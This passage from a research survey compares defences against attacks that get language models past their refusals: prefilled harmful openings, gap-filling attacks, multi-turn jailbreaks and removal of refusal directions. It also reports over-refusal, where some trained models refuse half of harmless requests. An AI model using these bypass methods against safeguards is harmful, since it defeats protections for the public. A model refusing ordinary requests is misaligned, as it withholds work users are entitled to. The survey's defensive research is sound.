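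Another method that works only during generation also does little against gap-based attacks. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, for LLaDA-1.5 on JailbreakBench, the method cut the attack success rate after a harmful opening from 38.0% to 3.0%, but cut the rate on the gap-based test only from 79.3% to 76.7%. A2D cut the same model's gap-based rate on that benchmark from 90.0% to zero. Steering can favour a refusal that already has some probability, but a refusal in a gap between two harmful passages may be too unlikely for this to work.

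### Could code models learn to leave a gap empty?

Left-to-right code models also fill gaps between fixed passages, where a refusal in words doesn't fit. The model can refuse with a stop token instead, which adds nothing to the program.

Jeung and colleagues tried a simple left-to-right version of A2D on two chat models, training them to predict end-of-text after part of a harmful text. The training cut the success rate of attacks that used a harmful opening from 47.5% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.3% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. On disguised tasks, the rate fell from 47.5% to 5.0% for Qwen but only from 41.3% to 30.6% for Llama. So the idea doesn't depend on diffusion, although these models had a user's request to judge, and a code model filling a gap may not have one.

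No published study appears to have trained a gap-filling code model to refuse. Some of the pieces exist separately:

- *PurpCode* (2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to handle malicious requests for code, but in a chat format.
- *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) applies preference training to models that use the gap-filling format, with no safety aim.
- *SynthCoder* (2025) trains gap-filling models to avoid annoying completions, such as copies of the surrounding code.

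What follows is therefore a proposal. Let $p$ and $s$ be the code before and after the gap, $h$ a harmful middle and $m$ a harmless one. The training could minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge k_0}\ln\pi_\theta(\text{stop}\mid p,s,h_{<k})\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\ln\pi_\theta(m_t\mid p,s,m_{<t})\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to stop at many points in the harmful code, much as Decoupled Refusal Training trains a chat model to output "sorry" at many points in a harmful response. The second term preserves ordinary completion.

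Many of the harmful middles should sit between ordinary prefixes and suffixes. Otherwise the model could learn to recognise suspicious surroundings and ignore what it is writing. But when the surroundings are ordinary and the gap is still empty, nothing yet indicates harm, so the starting point $k_0$ for training matters. If the data paired each ordinary file with one harmful and one harmless middle, and training began at the first token, the loss would be lowest when the model stopped immediately half the time, even in harmless files. Training should start at the first token only when the surrounding code already reveals a harmful purpose, and otherwise wait until the middle does.

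The harmless middles should include plenty of legitimate security code, such as network scanners and password testers, because it can look much like malicious code. A2D's safe responses to harmful-looking requests serve a similar purpose. *PurpCode* includes XSCode, a human-checked benchmark for unnecessary refusals in secure coding, which researchers could adapt to test gap-filling.

### What a silent stop would cost

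In a code editor, an empty completion normally means that nothing is missing, but it can also be a failure. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that base models often returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with the marker that closes a code block, probably because they treated the marker as the end of the document. So neither a programmer nor a researcher counting refusals can tell whether an empty completion is a refusal.

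A separate refusal token would remove the ambiguity, because the editor could display a short notice. Using an unfamiliar token may hurt performance on other tasks. When Jeung and colleagues replaced end-of-text with a symbol the model had never seen, the gap-based rate was still only 3.1%, but a general-knowledge score fell from 63.2 to 60.5. Backtracking models learned a special reset token without an obvious loss of this kind, so the effect may depend on the training.

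The model could also fill the gap with harmless code. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) proposes CodeShield, a defence that trains models to do this when the output must be code. In an editor, though, unrelated code that looks like a real suggestion could introduce bugs, which is arguably worse than leaving the gap empty.

Training a model to stop at many positions could also cut off legitimate completions. If the model had a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping at each token, it would cut short about 5% of 50-token completions. Bavarian and colleagues found that gap-filling models often make the opposite error, failing to stop in time and sometimes copying the suffix or repeating themselves indefinitely. More training on the stop token might therefore shorten some bad completions along with the good ones. A test would have to compare ordinary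 completions before and after training to separate the two effects.

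## Can training judge the whole response instead of its opening?

Recovery training, backtracking and A2D all teach a model to produce a set signal, such as "sorry", a reset token or an end-of-text token, at more places in a response. Other methods change what the model learns. Some leave the stock refusal out of the training examples, or reward the model for the safety of its finished answer. Others train its hidden states, or have it write a judgement before it answers. Each method could make safety depend less on the opening, or could only shift that dependence to another position.

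### Training without the refusal phrase

Most refusals combine a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", with a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what models learn from each part. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

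| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Reason, then statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

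A model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests without a stock opening, and it then refuses far fewer harmless ones. These mistaken refusals arise partly because the opening never varies. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Compliance was 55% with 15 different wordings of the refusal statement.

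A model can easily learn to associate a fixed opening with a single alarming word. Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training examples whose request contained "shoot". Compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless requests containing other alarming words barely changed for three of the four words tested.

These results concern which requests a model refuses, not how far into a response it can still refuse. A reason such as "that is illegal" also comes at the start of a response. Training on reasons alone made the model's first token less certain, so whether it refuses may depend less on that one word. But the main experiments don't test whether the model can recover after being given a harmful opening.

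### Scoring the finished answer

OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. The paper proposes *safe-completion training*, which judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.

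The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one scorer rates the safety $s$ of the finished response from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness $h$. The reward is their product:

$$r = h\,s$$

Both scorers read the request and the final answer, but not the model's reasoning. The following example uses invented scores to show how the reward might work for a question that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

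| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A flat refusal scores as low as a dangerous answer, so training pushes the model toward answers that are both safe and helpful. But multiplying the scores also lets a slightly unsafe answer outscore a safer one if it is helpful enough, as the last row shows.

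OpenAI built two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when the intent was plainly benign or malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

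The safe-completion model's safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition. Ratings from human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, provide more independent support. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time.

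The remaining failures were also less severe. Fewer of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, and human reviewers rated a third fewer responses clearly unsafe. The difference was larger between OpenAI's released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

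Theory gives a good reason to expect this training to affect later parts of the response. In Young's analysis, reinforcement learning can change the model's behavior at a position only if the choice of token there still affects the expected score. A flat refusal settles the score almost at once, but a general explanation can become unsafe in any later sentence that adds a dangerous detail, so its later tokens still affect the score.

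The same analysis suggests that the model may learn to withhold a dangerous detail without learning to stop after giving one. If a response already contains a violation severe enough to make $s$ zero, the reward is zero whatever the model writes next, so stopping doesn't increase it. For milder violations, stopping could keep the safety score from falling further.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues graded complete responses to ordinary prompts, which doesn't measure how far into a response the effects of safe-completion training reach. Measuring that would take a prefilling test or a comparison of next-token distributions along a harmful response. The training could plausibly make safety depend less on position, but their results don't show that it does.

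### Disrupting harmful hidden states

*Circuit breakers*, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train what happens inside the network while it processes harmful text. The model reads harmful answers, and training pushes its hidden states away from those of the original model. On harmless text, training keeps them close. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\max(0,\cos(h_\theta,h_0))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\lVert h_\theta-h_0\rVert\big],$$

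where $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the new and original hidden states for the same token. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The aim is to make the model's output fall apart into nonsense if it starts to write something harmful.

This loss covers tokens throughout a harmful answer and doesn't shrink where the next word is easy to predict, so it should avoid one proposed cause of shallow alignment.

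*ShallowDefend* later compared a related method, X-Boundary, with other defences against harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation, and found mixed results. X-Boundary raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of safe responses from 54.5% to 97.9% on conversations built from AdvBench, but only from 38.0% to 52.0% on conversations written by human testers. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused in XSB, a test of unnecessary refusals, from 30.0% to 50.3%.

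X-Boundary was hard to transfer to another model. Qwen3-8B's hidden states are about 18 times larger in magnitude than Llama's, so the training term that protects harmless text overwhelmed the one that disrupts harmful text. Training achieved nothing until the researchers corrected for the difference in scale. Even then, the average share of safe responses across five benchmarks rose only from 46.1% to 64.6%. These tests let users write only their own side of the conversation, so they don't show how a model trained with X-Boundary would respond if its own answer began with harmful text.

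### Building several ways to refuse

In many chat models, removing the refusal direction from the hidden states is enough to stop refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compare this to a safety system that fails open, letting everything through when one part breaks. Their training tries to give the model several independent ways to refuse:

1. Find the model's current refusal direction.
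2. Remove this direction, and all those found earlier, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with those directions missing, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the second step replaces each hidden state $h$ with

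$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

The model can't refuse in any of the old ways during training, so it has to develop a new one.

The average attack success rate across five models and six kinds of jailbreak fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. Models trained on recovery examples averaged 11.1%, mostly because Gemma-2-9B remained highly vulnerable. Another method, which trains models to resist harmful changes to their hidden states, reached 2.1%, statistically indistinguishable from 1.6%. The effect on harmless requests varied. On 50 such requests from XSTest, Llama-3-8B's compliance fell from 98% to 92%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 100% to 76%.

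Removing all ten trained directions from the fail-closed Llama-3-8B raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a version whose training had removed only the latest direction in each round, the rate reached 97% in the same test. Refusal in the fail-closed model therefore doesn't rely on those ten directions alone. But Coalson and Hong also searched the finished model for a new direction, and removing that single direction raised the rate to 17%, so refusal still depended somewhat on individual directions.

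They also tested prefilling, which means starting each response with 5 to 25 tokens of agreement. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% for the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, and changed little as the opening grew longer. For Llama-3-8B, it was between 83.5% and 87.5%.

Llama-3-8B had resisted the six jailbreaks best, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. A model can thus have several ways to refuse but use them only at the start of a response. The training makes this likely because its examples begin with a refusal and never show the model refusing after it has started to comply, even though the training removes directions at every token. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed at prefilling. The three models that did well show that redundancy can help beyond the opening, at least for 25 tokens.

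### Writing the decision down first

*ShallowDefend* lets a few tokens determine the rest of the response but trains the model to choose them well. In every turn, the model assesses what the user wants, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In one version of the reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward if its last decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. A simple rule can check both conditions, so this version needs no judge.

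Across five benchmarks of multi-turn attacks, this version raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. It also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On XSB, Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%. A model that refuses more than half of these harmless requests would frustrate many users, though the paper calls the reduction in helpfulness modest.

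The KL curve peaks around where the trained model would usually have written its decision. However, to compare the models on identical text, the researchers used the base model's ordinary answers, which contain no assessment or decision. The curve alone therefore can't separate the effect of a decision from the effect of position in the response.

The researchers got better evidence by replacing the model's assessment and decision with their own and letting it write only the reply. When the decision was to refuse, even an untrained model with the same instructions always replied safely. When the decision was to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones. The written decision therefore strongly affects the reply, but training made the reply less dependent on it.

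That extra protection didn't last far into the reply. When the researchers added the beginning of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse, a few tokens of it removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version, and no better once the harmful text was longer. ShallowDefend moved the sensitive position from the first words of the response to the decision, but later text can still override that decision.

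### Where reasoning models decide

Reasoning models could decide whether to refuse before they start to answer. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* encourages this by teaching models to reason about written safety policies. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and safe-completion training builds on it. Many smaller reasoning models instead learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, a process called *distillation*.

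In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four models write five separate lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each line of reasoning. Answers that shared reasoning agreed much more often than answers that shared only the prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't always determine the outcome.

The researchers chose prompts for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, then restarted the model after each sentence to find where the outcome was settled. In a distilled version of Llama, the first sentence was often enough to settle it, and openings with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to refusal or consistently to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became certain more gradually, as one would hope if the model were actually deliberating. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't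 show that deliberative alignment caused the difference.

On a broader set of prompts, Ri and colleagues found much less deliberation, including in GPT-OSS-20B. Once a model had written 20% of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer. The two studies are compatible because Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for gradual decisions only among prompts where the reasoning made a difference.

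Training these models on safety reasoning mostly made them refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. One method cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% on a deliberately difficult set of requests, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal from training models to decide whether to refuse before they start to reason, which would put the decision back at the beginning of the response.

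Studies of hidden states disagree about where refusal is lost. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, and disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success rates to below 10%.

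Yang, Yu and colleagues instead found that the refusal signal fell at the first reasoning token in the distilled Llama and Qwen models that Yin and colleagues also studied. These models usually begin with a word like "Okay", even when they later refuse. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the Qwen model.

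Yin and colleagues trained a probe on the final tokens of refusals and ordinary answers, while Yang, Yu and colleagues compared each reasoning model's hidden states with refusal directions from a related chat model. Both teams also made the models safer by changing the network or the text at the point they had identified. These models may lose refusals in more than one place.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for this, again using the distilled Llama. Changing the model's hidden states reversed a refusal in 39% of cases when the reasoning stayed the same, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the changed hidden states. About half of this last effect remained with the new reasoning in place after the researchers stopped changing the hidden states. Refusal in this model therefore depends on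 both the hidden states and the written reasoning, and either can partly restore the other.

### When a new location is enough

Moving the decision can be useful even if it leaves a weak point. Users of a hosted chatbot normally write only their own messages, so a decision in the model's output is harder for them to tamper with than one that depends on the wording of the request. ShallowDefend's developers designed it for this situation and say it won't withstand someone who can write freely in the model's part of the conversation, which anyone running an open-weight model can do.

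Training models to deliberate before answering has the same limit. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models had learned to reason about safety policies, yet a short harmful opening prevented most of their refusals. Even if an open-weight model makes better decisions before it answers, it still needs to be able to stop during the answer. Fail-closed training gave three of five models some of this ability, although it wasn't designed to.

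Safe-completion training has the strongest theoretical case for working throughout a response, and OpenAI's controlled pair of models would be ideal for testing it. Researchers could start both models' answers with the same harmful text at several lengths and, in a second test, with a safe general explanation that stops just before the dangerous detail. If the safe-completion model did better only in the second test, it would have learned to avoid starting harmful content but not to stop once it had begun. If it did better in both, and its advantage lasted as the harmful text grew longer, its safety would depend less on position than the refusal-trained model's.
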